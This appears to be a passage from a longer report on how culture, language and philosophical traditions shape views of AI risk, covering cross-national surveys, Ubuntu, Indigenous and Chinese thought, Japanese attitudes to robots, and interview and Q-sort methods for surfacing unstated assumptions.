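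Surveys that ask different questions can rank countries differently. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* reports that a person's view of AI "depends on where you live", and that people in Asia and Latin America are on average more positive. But in Pew's survey, Brazil was one of the most concerned countries. Only 14 percent of Indonesians told Pew they were more excited than concerned, while Ipsos has found about three-quarters of them excited.

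Both results can be right. Ipsos asks separately whether products and services that use AI make people excited and whether they make them nervous, and many people say yes to both. Another 49 percent of Indonesians told Pew they were equally concerned and excited, so at least 63 percent felt some excitement. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from differences in who answered. Ipsos polls people online, while Pew interviewed Indonesians face to face, and 43 percent of them had heard nothing about AI.

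### Control, connection and cameras

Two people can be equally worried about AI and still want different things from it. In *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (2024), Xiao Ge and colleagues asked Chinese and American respondents to imagine their ideal AI. Compared with European Americans, Chinese respondents placed less importance on controlling AI and more on connecting with it, and they were more willing to let it influence them. Ge and colleagues favour the explanation that European Americans tend to see a person as separate from the surroundings and acting on them, while Chinese people tend to see a person as part of the surroundings and open to their influence.

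This difference matters more for the study of frames than a difference in how much people worry would. People focused on existential risk, from I. J. Good to MIRI, have seen loss of control as the failure to prevent. Someone who mainly wants a connection with AI might define failure differently, perhaps as a machine that obeys people without caring about them. Hinton's suggestion of giving AI maternal instincts might sound less odd to them. But Ge and colleagues called their evidence preliminary, and their respondents were describing an ideal AI, which by definition hasn't gone wrong. They may want more control over a dangerous one.

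The study also found differences within the United States. African American respondents resembled the Chinese respondents in some ways and the European Americans in others. A single figure for all Americans would have hidden this.

In *AI Eyes on the Road*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 601 people in China, Europe and the United States to rate how acceptable they found three kinds of traffic surveillance, on a scale from 1 to 7. In the first, human operators watch footage from ordinary cameras. In the second, AI analyses the footage and reports accidents and offences to officers. In the third, AI also recognises offenders' faces, and a roadside screen publicly shames them by showing their photographs, names and ID details. The table shows the average ratings, adjusted for age and gender.

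| System | China | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cameras | 4.99 | 4.93 | 4.86 |
| AI cameras | 5.04 | 4.00 | 3.74 |
| AI cameras with public shaming | 4.77 | 3.01 | 3.18 |

The three groups accepted ordinary cameras about equally. Adding AI lowered acceptance by about a point in Europe and the United States but made no real difference in China. Adding public shaming to the AI cameras lowered acceptance in all three groups, though only by about a quarter of a point in China. The Europeans and Americans also saw AI cameras as less capable than ordinary ones, so part of the disagreement was over the factual question of whether AI would make the roads safer.

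The study's main weakness is its sample. Wang and colleagues recruited people online and by snowball sampling, in which participants pass the survey on to people they know. They also didn't ask about education. The 197 Chinese respondents may therefore differ from most Chinese people in ways that affect their views of AI.

Larger projects have asked what people around the world want from AI, but few can compare countries. The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* draws on seven rounds of questions to more than 6,000 people in 70 countries, using software that asks participants for their reasons as well as their answers. The organization's *Built on Shared Knowledge* describes the eighth round, which asked 1,041 people in 64 countries what economic future they wanted from AI, an average of 16 people per country. If half of a random sample of 16 say yes to a question,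 the margin of error is about 25 percentage points either way. The full sample can represent the world reasonably well but give almost no information about a single country such as Peru.

Anthropic's *What 81,000 people* used a version of the company's chatbot, Claude, to interview 80,508 people in 159 countries about their hopes and concerns. All were volunteers with Claude accounts. Pew found that 49 percent of adults in Kenya had heard nothing about AI, so people with Claude accounts there must be an unusual group. Comparing them with Canadian users would partly compare who uses Claude in each country.

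### Income, experience and trust

Wang and colleagues suggest that people in collectivist societies may accept surveillance as a common good, while people in individualist ones put more weight on privacy. They acknowledge that they did not test this, and their questionnaire did not measure collectivism. Culture is therefore one of several possible explanations, and the others are easier to check.

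Income does not fully explain why concern about AI differs between countries. Poushter and colleagues report a strong correlation (0.81) between a country's GDP per head and the share of its people who have heard a lot about AI, but this measures awareness rather than concern. South Korea and Japan are much richer than Brazil and much less concerned, while the United States is richer still and about as concerned as Brazil.

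In many countries, people who have heard a lot about AI are more likely than others to be excited about it. In South Korea, for example, 39 percent of them were mainly excited, compared with 19 percent of those who had heard a little. Comparisons between countries don't clearly show the same pattern. Pew didn't publish a correlation between how much people in each country had heard about AI and how concerned they were, but its country figures give a value of +0.36, meaning that better-informed countries were slightly more concerned. The correlation falls to +0.23 after excluding people who gave no answer, who were most common where few had heard of AI. With only 25 countries, neither value is distinguishable from chance.

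Wang and colleagues point out that people in China already encounter AI in payments and policing. This direct experience, rather than just having heard about AI, could explain why AI cameras bothered them less. Familiarity would also explain why the three groups agreed about ordinary cameras, which have been on all their roads for decades. If the groups had different cultural attitudes to surveillance, they should have disagreed about ordinary cameras too.

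Concern about AI is more closely related to trust in government. In the same figures, the correlation between concern and trust in one's own country to regulate AI is −0.51, which accounts for about a quarter of the variance between countries. Leaving out people who gave no answer hardly changes this. Greece has the least trust and is among the most concerned, while India has the most trust and little concern. There are exceptions, such as Australia, where 65 percent trust their country to regulate AI and 49 percent are mainly concerned.

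The relationship also holds inside most of the countries. In Greece, 51 percent of people who were mainly excited about AI trusted their country on it, compared with 16 percent of those who were mainly concerned. It is less clear which attitude comes first. People who trust their officials may worry less about AI, but people who like AI may also think that regulating it will be easy, and some people may be both more trusting and more excited because they are more content in general. Other research supports the view that institutions partly shape attitudes to AI. Biały and colleagues found studies in which trust in institutions stood in for confidence in the AI systems themselves. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, cite work by Gillespie and colleagues in which institutional safeguards explained more of people's trust in AI than their age, sex or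 education did.

Repeating the traffic survey in Taiwan would be one way to separate culture from politics and familiarity, because Taiwan shares much of its language and heritage with mainland China but has a different government and different policing. The cultural explanation would look much stronger if Taiwanese respondents accepted AI cameras as readily as mainland respondents did, and much weaker if they answered like Europeans.

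### Are they answering the same question?

These comparisons all assume that people in different countries understood the question and used the answer options in the same way. Charles Lau and Alvin Nugroho of Gallup, which is asking about AI in more than 140 countries in 2026, doubt that this is easy to achieve. In *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, they point out that a question that is clear to people in one country may confuse people in another who have rarely encountered AI.

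In Pew's survey, interviewers first described AI as something "designed to learn tasks that humans typically do", such as recognising speech or pictures, and asked how much people had heard about it. They then asked how its increased use made people feel. In Kenya, 49 percent had heard nothing about AI, but only 10 percent declined to say how they felt. So at least 39 percent of Kenyans reported feelings about something they had apparently just learnt of from the interviewer. Americans answering the same question could draw on years of news and films. In India, by contrast, 26 percent gave no answer. Nineteen percent of all Indian respondents were mainly concerned, which is 26 percent of those who answered.

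Translation adds further differences. The Spanish word *excitado* usually means sexually aroused, so a careful translator of "excited" has to choose something closer to "enthusiastic", which isn't quite the same feeling. Wang and colleagues avoided some of these problems by offering their survey only in English and Chinese, but many of the Europeans must then have answered in a second language.

Even people who answer in the same language can mean different things by a word. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed what 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries wrote when asked how an AI should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49 percent, but some of the people who asked for it wanted claims with sources, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted the AI to give unpopular views. They also describe separate discussions of AI in education, in which participants in Nigeria,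 Japan and Germany all valued accessibility. The Nigerians took it to mean good output, while the Japanese and Germans took it to mean teaching adapted to the individual.

### A gap made of nothing but habit

Response style is a habit of answering that has nothing to do with the subject of the question. Suppose that in each of two countries 80 percent of people think AI is dangerous and 20 percent think it isn't, all with the same degree of conviction. A pollster asks them to rate the statement "AI is dangerous" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). In the first country people like to sound definite, so those who agree choose 7 and the rest choose 1. In the second, people think it rash to use the ends of a scale, so they choose 5 or 3. The averages are:

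- first country: 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 1 = 5.8
- second country: 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 3 = 4.6

A newspaper would report that the first country is much more worried, though the two hold the same beliefs. Adding the opposite statement, "AI is harmless", wouldn't fix this. Its averages would be 2.2 and 3.4, and subtracting them from 8, so that high scores mean worry again, would give the same 5.8 and 4.6 as before. Reversed statements help when people agree with whatever the interviewer reads out, because their answers to the two statements cancel out. To deal with a preference for the ends or the middle of the scale, the pollster could compare the share of people who agree, which is 80 percent in both countries.

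Response style is a poor explanation for the gap over AI cameras. Two of the four statements in Wang and colleagues' acceptance scale were negative, so a habit of agreeing would mostly have cancelled out. A tendency to give extreme or moderate answers can push a country's average away from the midpoint or towards it, but can't move it to the other side. On public shaming, the Chinese average was above the midpoint of 4 and the other two countries' averages were below it. If Chinese respondents gave higher ratings in general, they should also have rated ordinary cameras higher.

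A preference for middle answers is harder to rule out in Pew's results. South Koreans may look calm partly because 61 percent of them chose the middle answer. But those who took a side were more often excited than concerned, while Americans who took a side were five times as often concerned as excited. A preference for the middle answer can't easily explain that difference.

### Four governments tell one story

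Governments seem to differ less than their citizens in how they present AI. In *Talking AI into Being* (2022), Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach found that China, the United States, France and Germany argue for their national AI strategies in strikingly similar ways. Each government presents AI as inevitable and hugely disruptive, recalls the nation's great achievements, warns of foreign competition, and concludes that the country's leaders must act.

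The strategies diverge only after that point. Bareis and Katzenbach describe the futures the strategies promise, or their sociotechnical imaginaries, as remarkably different. France presented its strategy under the slogan "AI for Humanity", Germany wanted "AI made in Germany" to become a mark of quality, and China aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030.

Inevitability did not meet the test for a shared assumption among the opposing camps, but it comes closer among these four governments. None of them disputes it in its strategy, and denying it would change the question from how to win or manage the race to whether to race at all. There is also informed dissent, since DAIR denies it. Culture would not easily explain the governments' agreement, because the four countries differ in language, political system and tradition.

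The strategies may be similar for more mundane reasons. Governments write national AI strategies to justify spending money and attention on AI, so a government that thought AI avoidable or unimportant wouldn't write one. Governments also copy one another. The study is therefore good evidence of what officials wrote to justify funding, but weaker evidence of what they believed. It also can't show whether citizens agree with the strategies, all of which predate ChatGPT.

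### One word for safety and security

Chinese uses the word *anquan* for both "safety" and "security". *Shipin anquan* is food safety, *wangluo anquan* is cybersecurity and *guojia anquan* is national security. Speakers can tell from context which is meant, and they can add words to be more precise, but they don't have to choose between the two meanings when they use the basic term.

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", but English speakers who argue about AI have to choose between them, as the British government did when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. A translator who used *anquan* in both names would have produced the same name twice. Translating from Chinese is also a problem. In 2024 a Chinese standards committee, TC260, published basic *anquan* requirements for generative AI services, which English speakers have translated as both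 "safety" and "security" requirements. The risks they list begin with content that violates "core socialist values", such as incitement to overthrow the state, which few members of the AI Alignment Forum would expect to find under AI safety.

Using one word for both safety and security, as Chinese does with *anquan*, doesn't necessarily make people see accidents and attacks as one kind of problem. German also uses one word, *Sicherheit*, for both, and nobody infers that Germans can't tell an accident from an attack. The TC260 list is probably broad more because of what the Chinese state wants to control than because of what *anquan* means. But the word does make some misunderstandings more likely. If an American and a Chinese official agree to cooperate on "AI safety" and *AI anquan*, each could believe that the agreement covers the dangers on his own list.

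### What to call the talks

In September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States and China agreed to keep talking about AI but used different names for the talks. The U.S. government announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), and said both sides had agreed to the term. The Chinese government said it valued the U.S. use of the term. But its own statement a day later referred to the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

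The two accounts don't strictly contradict each other, because a government can accept or even welcome its partner's name for a meeting and still use its own.

The names suggest different agendas. "Super intelligence" directs attention to future systems, and to who will build them first and whether anyone can control them. "AI" also covers the systems people already use, as well as the chip trade, military drones and jobs. A Chinese negotiator could more easily complain about American export controls at a dialogue on AI than at one on super intelligence. Neither government has said that it chose its words for this reason, so the link between name and agenda is a guess.

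Chinese has an established term for superintelligence, *chaoji zhineng*, which Beijing could have used, so this difference, unlike the one over *anquan*, doesn't come from a gap in vocabulary. A handful of officials made the choice, so it isn't evidence of how Chinese or American people think about AI. The two sides plan to hold their next exchange by November, and if they issue a joint text, they will have to agree on a title in each language.

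## What other ways of thinking about AI risk come from other traditions?

Philosophers, artists and engineers have explained how AI looks from within Ubuntu, several Indigenous traditions, Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism. They give their reasons at greater length than survey respondents, who rarely get the chance, while the officials who named the AI talks gave no reasons for their choice of words. Their writing is poor evidence of what whole populations believe, but it is better evidence of whether an informed person can start thinking about AI from something other than loss of control.

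### A person through other people

Ubuntu is a southern African ethical tradition, often summed up in the saying that a person is a person through other people. Sabelo Mhlambi, a computer scientist, applied it to AI in a 2020 paper for Harvard's Carr Center for Human Rights Policy. He began with the Western idea that rationality makes someone a person. According to his abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *From Rationality to Relationality*, the development of AI has depended on this idea. If the idea is right, a machine that reasons well enough starts to look like a person.

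Mhlambi thinks that people become persons through their relationships. Berkman Klein Center's *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020) summarises his view that AI's harms violate this relational personhood. He mostly has in mind software that decides who gets a loan, a job interview or bail. If a court's software rates a defendant as high-risk because many of his neighbours have criminal records, for example, it treats his ties to other people only as evidence against him.

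*Research summary* (Wright, 2020) sets out Mhlambi's five criticisms of AI. Designers leave out marginalised communities, use data that reflects existing inequality, and offer technical repairs after the damage is done. Companies trade in people's digital selves, and a few organisations hold most of the resources and power. All five criticisms could apply to a system that obeys its owner perfectly, so better control by the owner wouldn't help.

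Mhlambi's remedy is to involve the people affected, which takes time. In an interview quoted by the Berkman Klein Center (2020), he said that a process seeking fairness and consensus "is always going to be slow", and that this was fine. Dario Amodei wants to pace AI because he thinks it is dangerous, whereas Mhlambi would presumably want slow consultation even for a system that nobody thought could escape human control.

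Later work has extended the idea to data. The University of Cape Town's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) contrasts it with the usual model, in which privacy is an individual's right to control access to her data and consent is a single transaction. Under that model, a woman can agree to send her DNA to a genealogy company even though it also reveals a lot about her brothers, who have not consented. *Beyond a buzzword* adds that Ubuntu is one of several relational frameworks that could support this criticism. *Are certain African ethical values at risk from artificial intelligence* puts more of the blame on business, arguing that the drive to maximise profit threatens both relationships and human dignity.

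African philosophers disagree about how much a community may ask of its members. Ifeanyi Menkiti held that people become full persons gradually, by taking up a place in a community. Kwame Gyekye replied that individuals have worth and rights that do not come from the community. If a village voted to share everyone's health records with an AI company, Gyekye's view would give a villager who objected a much stronger case for refusing than Menkiti's would. Some African scholars distrust describing technology in terms of relationships altogether. They fear that blurring the lines between humans, animals and machines will make it easier for companies to treat African minds and bodies as raw material for data. They would rather defend personal and national sovereignty.

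### Machines as relatives

*Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Position Paper* (Lewis, 2020) collects essays, stories, artworks and design guidelines from a working group of mostly Indigenous people. According to Davidson (2020), the members came from Aotearoa (New Zealand), Australia, North America and the Pacific, and their discussions lasted 20 months and included two workshops. *Protocol* here means the customary rules for behaving properly towards other people, places and beings.

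Several contributors asked whether AI could be a kind of relative. The artist Suzanne Kite drew on Lakota thought, in which stones can have spirits and people can have obligations to them. Computers are made of minerals, so a Lakota builder might owe something to the material before any software runs on it. Kite modelled her advice for building a computer on the careful way Lakota people build a sweat lodge, starting with where the stones come from.

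The kinship view draws attention to two dangers. One is damage to the land, so the working group's guidelines cover a machine's whole life, from mining its materials to disposing of it. The other is that people will treat AI as a slave and get used to being masters. Most writers on alignment worry that control will fail, but the kinship view suggests that successful control could also do harm. Joe Carlsmith reached the same idea through different reasoning.

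Under the guidelines, developers should also start with the needs of a particular place and let communities govern their own data. Two of the contributors, Keoni Mahelona and Peter-Lucas Jones, run a Māori broadcaster that built speech-recognition software for the Māori language and kept the recordings under Māori control. Their project is a practical answer to the question of who should own the speech a machine learns from, which alignment researchers seldom ask.

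The group did not claim to speak for all Indigenous people, and wrote in its paper that there is no single Indigenous perspective. Its ideas can also conflict. A community that owns its data treats the recordings as a kind of property, while someone who regards a machine as kin might hesitate to call any part of it property. Indigenous people who want nothing to do with AI were also unlikely to attend workshops on how to build it well.

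The Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group reports that its discussions led to a research programme called Abundant Intelligences. Tiribelli (2026) has since argued in *Decolonizing AI Ethics and Governance* that mainstream AI ethics rests mainly on Western ideas of personhood and so fails to address harms to Indigenous peoples, values and identities. For example, a developer might remove every insult from a chatbot's output but still have trained it on sacred stories that only certain people may tell.

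### Why some Chinese philosophers were less alarmed

Bing Song, who directs the Berggruen Institute's China Center, asked Chinese philosophers and scientists what they thought of AI and published some of their answers in *Intelligence and Wisdom* (Song, 2021). According to the publisher's description, there was much less panic in China than in the West about AI's existential risks, partly because Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism don't treat humanity as supreme in the universe. By this reasoning, people have always lived alongside other forms of existence, so they might manage to live alongside programs too.

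On this view, AI is a newcomer to a world that was never exclusively human, and Western fear of AI comes partly from overestimating humanity's rank. But according to the same description, many of the philosophers doubted that machines would ever become more intelligent than people. That doubt alone could explain their calm. Yann LeCun is just as calm about extinction, so a Daoist outlook isn't necessary for such calm. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to ask Chinese philosophers who expect superintelligence how worried they are.

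The book includes an essay by Zeng Yi, an AI scientist in Beijing, on building a harmonious society of humans and AI. In 2023 he also signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In the same book, Zhao Tingyang, one of China's best-known philosophers, called limitless technological progress an uncertain gamble. The table of contents in Warp, Weft, and Way's *New Book* also lists Chenyang Li's chapter "The Artificial Intelligence Challenge and the End of Humanity".

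In her introduction, quoted by the Berggruen Institute, Song says that many of her authors, like their Western counterparts, were deeply concerned about the loss of human autonomy. Confucians have a particular reason for this concern, because they think people become good by practising. In his chapter, Stephen Angle asks whether AI can lead us to genuine virtue. For example, an app might remind a man to ring his mother every Sunday and suggest what to say. She would get her calls, but he might never learn to think of her without the app. The harm would grow as the app improved, even though he remained free to switch it off.

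The policy implications are vaguer. In later lecture slides for the University of Tokyo, Song discusses *gongsheng*, the Chinese word for symbiosis, which she translates as "co-becoming". It means that beings shape one another as they develop, so a sensible policy would consider how living with AI changes people as well as what AI does. That might justify limits on AI companions or tutoring software, but it offers little guidance on whether to build a superintelligence.

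### More than one kind of technology

Yuk Hui, a philosopher from Hong Kong who first trained as a computer engineer, disputes the idea that technology is a single thing that some countries have more of than others. In *Singularity Vs. Daoist Robots*, he describes *cosmotechnics* as the way a people's worldview enters into its technology. All peoples make tools, but their ideas about the order of the universe affect what they make and what they think it is for.

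His favourite illustration is a story from the Daoist classic *Zhuangzi*. A cook has used the same knife for nineteen years without sharpening it, because he guides the blade through the gaps between an ox's bones. He has kept the blade sharp by improving his understanding of the ox, where an engineer might have invented harder steel. For him, skill with a tool is inseparable from knowing how to live.

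Hui (2017), in *Cosmotechnics as Cosmopolitics*, argued that globalisation had spread one region's worldview by technical and economic means until people mistook it for a universal one. He therefore sees uniformity as the danger in AI. If every country builds the same systems to win the same race, people will lose the ability to imagine any others, even if the systems are safe. Hui (2023), in *ChatGPT, or the Eschatology of Machines*, extended the criticism to eschatological (end-of-the-world) predictions about AI. He thinks stories in which machines finally replace humanity distract people from deciding how to live with machines.

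Hui wants *technodiversity*, meaning many technologies that grow out of different ways of life. It is hard to say what this would require of an AI laboratory. Nobody has built a Daoist language model, and one trained on Daoist texts with the usual methods would only be a standard model with unusual training data. Hui could reply that he is trying to reopen a question and that it is too early to demand a product.

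Other Chinese thinkers have held views opposed to Hui's. He says that China's modernisers have spent 150 years embracing technology as a means of human dominion, so China has mostly taken the opposite approach to his. He also disagrees with Mou Zongsan, a leading twentieth-century Confucian, who thought that the moral mind could deliberately step back and make room for science. Hui thinks this underestimates how much technology changes the people who adopt it.

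### Do animist beliefs make the Japanese welcome robots?

The best-known claim that religion shapes attitudes to intelligent machines is about Japan. MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho set it out sympathetically before testing it in *Does Japan really have robot mania?* (2008). Shinto, Japan's native religion, grew out of animism, the belief that spirits can inhabit objects. If a tree or stone can have a spirit, so can a robot. The Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori has proposed that robots could realise their Buddha-nature. In the Bible, by contrast, God makes humans in his own image and forbids idols, so building a humanlike machine may seem to usurp God's role.

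Popular culture seems to fit the claim that animism makes the Japanese fonder of robots than other people are. Hollywood's robots often revolt, while Astro Boy, Japan's most famous robot, fights crime. But the claim is true only if the Japanese are both fonder of robots and fonder of them because of animism.

Bartneck, Nomura and colleagues (2005), in *A cross-cultural study on attitudes towards robots*, tested the first part with 53 Japanese, 24 Dutch and 19 Chinese participants, mostly students. The Japanese participants were significantly more worried than the others about how robots would affect society. The study was small, and all the Chinese participants lived in the Netherlands.

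In *The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo*, Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues (2007) then gave the same 14-item questionnaire to 467 people in seven countries. They recruited about half of them from online groups for fans of Aibo, Sony's robot dog. The last three columns show average scores from 1 to 5, with higher scores meaning more negative attitudes.

| Country | People | From Aibo groups | Interacting with robots | Effect on society | Robots and emotions |
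|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 59 | 63% | 1.49 | 2.32 | 2.77 |
| Britain | 58 | 50% | 1.67 | 2.71 | 2.62 |
| Japan | 135 | 60% | 1.75 | 2.63 | 2.84 |
| Netherlands | 41 | 32% | 2.05 | 2.61 | 2.71 |
| Germany | 109 | 38% | 2.10 | 2.94 | 2.49 |
| China | 44 | 55% | 2.17 | 2.83 | 2.60 |
| Mexico | 21 | 24% | 3.64 | 3.09 | 2.30 |

The Japanese were more comfortable interacting with robots than the Chinese and Germans were, but no more comfortable than the Americans. They had the most negative average score on emotions, but only the difference from Germany was statistically significant, and barely. Bartneck and colleagues concluded that the Japanese were concerned about robots' effect on society, but in their data four of the other six countries scored higher on this concern.

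The way participants were recruited also makes the countries harder to compare. Across the whole sample, Aibo fans were more positive about robots than other participants, though the difference varied by country. The United States sample had the largest share of fans and the Mexican sample had the smallest. Bartneck and colleagues accounted for this in their main analysis and found that nationality still mattered, but the averages in the table combine fans and students in proportions that differ by country.

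To avoid recruiting mainly robot fans, MacDorman and colleagues emailed random samples of academic staff at Indiana University and Osaka University, and 731 people completed at least part of the study. Because 95 percent of the Japanese participants were men, the fairest comparison is between the men at each university. Both groups of men clearly preferred people to robots, but the Japanese were a little more favourable to robots. On a scale from −3 (strongly prefer people) to +3 (strongly prefer robots), the Japanese averaged −1.76 and the Americans −2.23. On a scale of warmth towards robots from −5 to +5, the Japanese averaged 0.94 and the Americans 0.42.

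Politeness or national reputation can affect answers like these, so the researchers added an *implicit association test*, which measures how quickly people sort things. In one round, participants pressed one key for robots or unpleasant words and another for humans or pleasant words. In another, robots shared a key with pleasant words. Someone who associates robots with unpleasant things should be faster in the first round. The score compares the two speeds, and zero means no difference.

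Japanese and American men both scored −0.40, so they associated humans with pleasant words equally strongly. In a second test, which used pictures of weapons, both groups linked weapons more with robots than with humans, but the link was stronger for the Americans (0.23) than for the Japanese (0.15). This is the only implicit result that partly supports the popular view. MacDorman and colleagues caution that such tests may pick up associations from the surrounding culture that people don't personally endorse, and American robotics has had a lot of military funding.

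Later results have been similar. *A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents* (Diana, Kawahara and colleagues, 2022) studied 669 Japanese and Dutch people. The Japanese participants reported more positive attitudes, but the implicit measures showed no difference. *Cultural Variations in Human-Agent Interaction* (Kanya, 2024), a diploma thesis from Vienna, also failed to confirm Japan's reputation for being robot-friendly. In Pew's survey about AI in daily life, Japanese respondents gave almost the same answers as Germans.

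None of these studies measured animist belief, so they can't rule out the second part of the claim. In interviews, Japanese robotics researchers often told MacDorman and his colleagues that Shinto animism explained their country's acceptance of robots, but none admitted to being an animist. A defender could say that a religion shapes habits long after people stop believing in it. Researchers could test this by measuring how readily people within Japan attribute spirits to objects and whether those who do so more readily are warmer towards robots.

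There are more ordinary explanations for Japan's many robots. MacDorman and colleagues point out that Japanese firms tended to retrain workers whose jobs they automated, that Japan trained many engineers, and that its government hoped robots would help care for an ageing population. An American factory worker who expected to lose his job to a robot had reason to dislike it whatever his religious beliefs.

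### Who speaks for a tradition?

The Japanese case is a reason to read the other four bodies of work cautiously. Western journalists and Japanese engineers repeated a simple religious explanation for a difference that turned out to be small. Critics call this kind of mistake *essentialism*, the assumption that a people or tradition has a fixed essence that explains what its members think.

A few authors can easily end up representing millions of people who never chose them. Angle, one of the "Chinese philosophers" in Song's subtitle, is an American who teaches in Connecticut. Hui works in Europe, and his site now advertises his book *Kant Machine* (Digital Milieu, *Cosmotechnics as cosmopolitics*, 2017). Both men know Chinese philosophy well, but finding out what people in Chengdu think of AI requires asking some of them.

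Outsiders also tend to treat a tradition as uniform. *Centering Africa as context and driver for Global Health Ethics* objects to scholars who write as though Ubuntu were Africa's only contribution to ethics. It points to African thinkers who have emphasised movement and encounters with strangers, and who are comfortable without an absolute line between African and non-African. Bernard Matolino and Wenceslaus Kwindingwi had gone further in their 2013 article "The End of Ubuntu", arguing that political elites had promoted Ubuntu as a return to a lost way of life that no longer suited modern Africa. Other African philosophers defended Ubuntu.

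Turning a tradition into principles can remove what made it different. *The role of the African value of Ubuntu in global AI inclusion* looks for principles within Ubuntu that prescribe the virtues AI ethics needs. Policymakers can use such principles, but if the resulting list consists of "fairness", "inclusion" and "accountability", a company in California could adopt it without changing anything, because its own list already includes them. P2P Foundation's *Guidelines for Indigenous-Centred AI Design* shows the risk in another form. It describes the Indigenous guidelines as open to any group and defines "ethical" as "aligning with Indigenous perspectives", although the working group denied that there was a single Indigenous perspective.

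We can test whether a principle adds to the usual list by asking whether it forbids anything the list allows. Ubuntu passes this test when people use it to argue that one person's consent isn't enough to release data about her whole family, but not when they use it only to recommend diverse teams and clear documentation.

### What a single dissenter can show

People who use these traditions can answer the charge of essentialism well if they limit their claim to showing that an assumption is optional. For two thousand years, mathematicians tried to prove Euclid's postulate about parallel lines from his other assumptions. In the nineteenth century, János Bolyai and Nikolai Lobachevsky worked out a geometry without it. Almost nobody else used their geometry, but this didn't matter, because they wanted to know whether the postulate was optional, and that didn't depend on how many geometers accepted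 it.

Similarly, Mhlambi's work can show that it is possible to think carefully about AI without equating personhood with rationality, even if most southern Africans don't agree with him. The third condition of the test for shared assumptions requires only that informed people elsewhere deny the assumption. We would need a survey to show that "Africans" or "the Chinese" deny it.

This reply has the drawback of making the tradition itself less important. Feminist philosophers in Europe and North America have also argued that relationships make people who they are, and they would serve equally well as dissenters. Ubuntu thinkers still deserve credit for the ideas they developed, but the argument then has to succeed on its merits, without gaining authority from being African.

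Hui's challenge shows how the test works. People who want to accelerate, pace or pause AI, including Andreessen, the AI Futures Project and MIRI, all seem to assume that AI can develop along only one path, and they argue about how fast to go. But DAIR has already questioned this assumption within the wider debate, since its principles leave room for communities to imagine other technologies or refuse them.

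A better candidate is the belief that humans should stay in charge of AI for as long as they can. None of the five participants on the earlier list (MIRI, Andreessen, DAIR, Narayanan and Kapoor, and the AI Futures Project) clearly disputes it. Denying it would change the question from how to keep control to how to share the world with other capable beings. Some of the Indigenous contributors and some of Song's philosophers come close to denying it, but many of the philosophers also fear for human autonomy. The third condition is therefore only partly met.

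Even if humans don't have to stay in charge of AI, giving up control might be a terrible idea. People can regard a powerful machine as a relative without it feeling the same way about them, and MIRI argues that it probably wouldn't. Hawaiians and Māori have long experience of living alongside better-armed newcomers who did not treat them as kin. Kinship creates obligations on both sides, so anyone who wants to live with AI as kin still has to find out whether a machine can meet its obligations.

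## How can researchers draw out assumptions that people do not state?

A dissenter such as Mhlambi can show that an assumption is optional, but somebody has to find the assumption first. Asking directly rarely works, because an alignment researcher who lists what she takes for granted will list things she has already thought about. Researchers have therefore tried indirect methods. One computer scientist began by keeping notes on his own washing-up. Others let people talk freely, have them rank statements, analyse news stories, or compare what organisations say with what they do.

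### Letting people talk

Granger Morgan, Baruch Fischhoff and two colleagues described *mental models interviews* in their book *Risk Communication* (2002). A mental model is a person's working idea of how a hazard arises and what can stop it. The method has five steps:

1. Specialists draw a diagram of the hazard, with arrows from each cause to whatever it affects.
2. An interviewer asks members of the public to talk, starting with something as open as "Tell me about radon". She follows up whatever they mention, and only later raises topics they left out.
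3. Coders match each remark to a part of the diagram and note the remarks that have no place in it.
4. A questionnaire for a larger sample measures how common each belief is.
5. The researchers write a message about the hazard and test it.

The interviewer holds back her own topics so that she doesn't put ideas into people's heads. Interviews done this way about radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses, showed that some people believed it contaminates a house permanently. Someone who believes that has little reason to test for it. Radon has a half-life of under four days, and a specialist who knows this might never think to ask whether people think the contamination is permanent.

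Researchers can hear most common beliefs in a few dozen interviews. If one person in ten holds a belief and would mention it, the chance of hearing it at least once in 25 interviews is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or 93 percent. For a belief held by one person in fifty, the chance is only 40 percent.

The specialists' diagram is the weak point when the subject is AI. Specialists agree about how radon gets into a cellar, but MIRI would draw a different diagram of AI risk from Narayanan and Kapoor. Researchers who used either diagram would record some of the other side's beliefs as public misconceptions. FrameWorks did something similar when it counted a fall in fears of takeover as better understanding. Researchers could reduce the problem by using two diagrams, one from each side. The remarks that fit neither would then be the most interesting, because they might show what both sides had left out.

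Interviews with specialists can also reveal views they have never published. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports 17 semi-structured interviews with AI safety experts, a looser method that uses no diagram. The aim was to learn which beliefs the community shares, many of which "exist only in people's heads". But silence about a belief is hard to interpret in any interview. If five of the 17 express a belief, at least five hold it, but the other twelve may reject it, may never have considered it, or may think it too obvious to mention.

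### Making people rank statements

In *Q methodology*, which William Stephenson introduced in 1935, people express their views by sorting statements, so they don't need to explain themselves. Bush (2024) recommends it for subjects on which people have no ready-made account to give. The researcher collects the things people say about a subject, called the *concourse*, and chooses a few dozen statements. Each participant then sorts these onto a grid from "least like my view" to "most like my view". The grid has only a few places at each end, so participants can't call everything important.

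Moon and Shim (2026) used Q methodology to study how South Korean students relate to chatbots in *A Q Methodological Study on Algorithmic Intimacy, Social Connection, Well-Being*. They took 46 statements from earlier research and 65 from interviews with ten students, then cut the 111 to 40. Fifty-six students sorted these, and the analysis found four groups, including "Relationship-Negating Instrumentalists" and "Autonomy Defenders".

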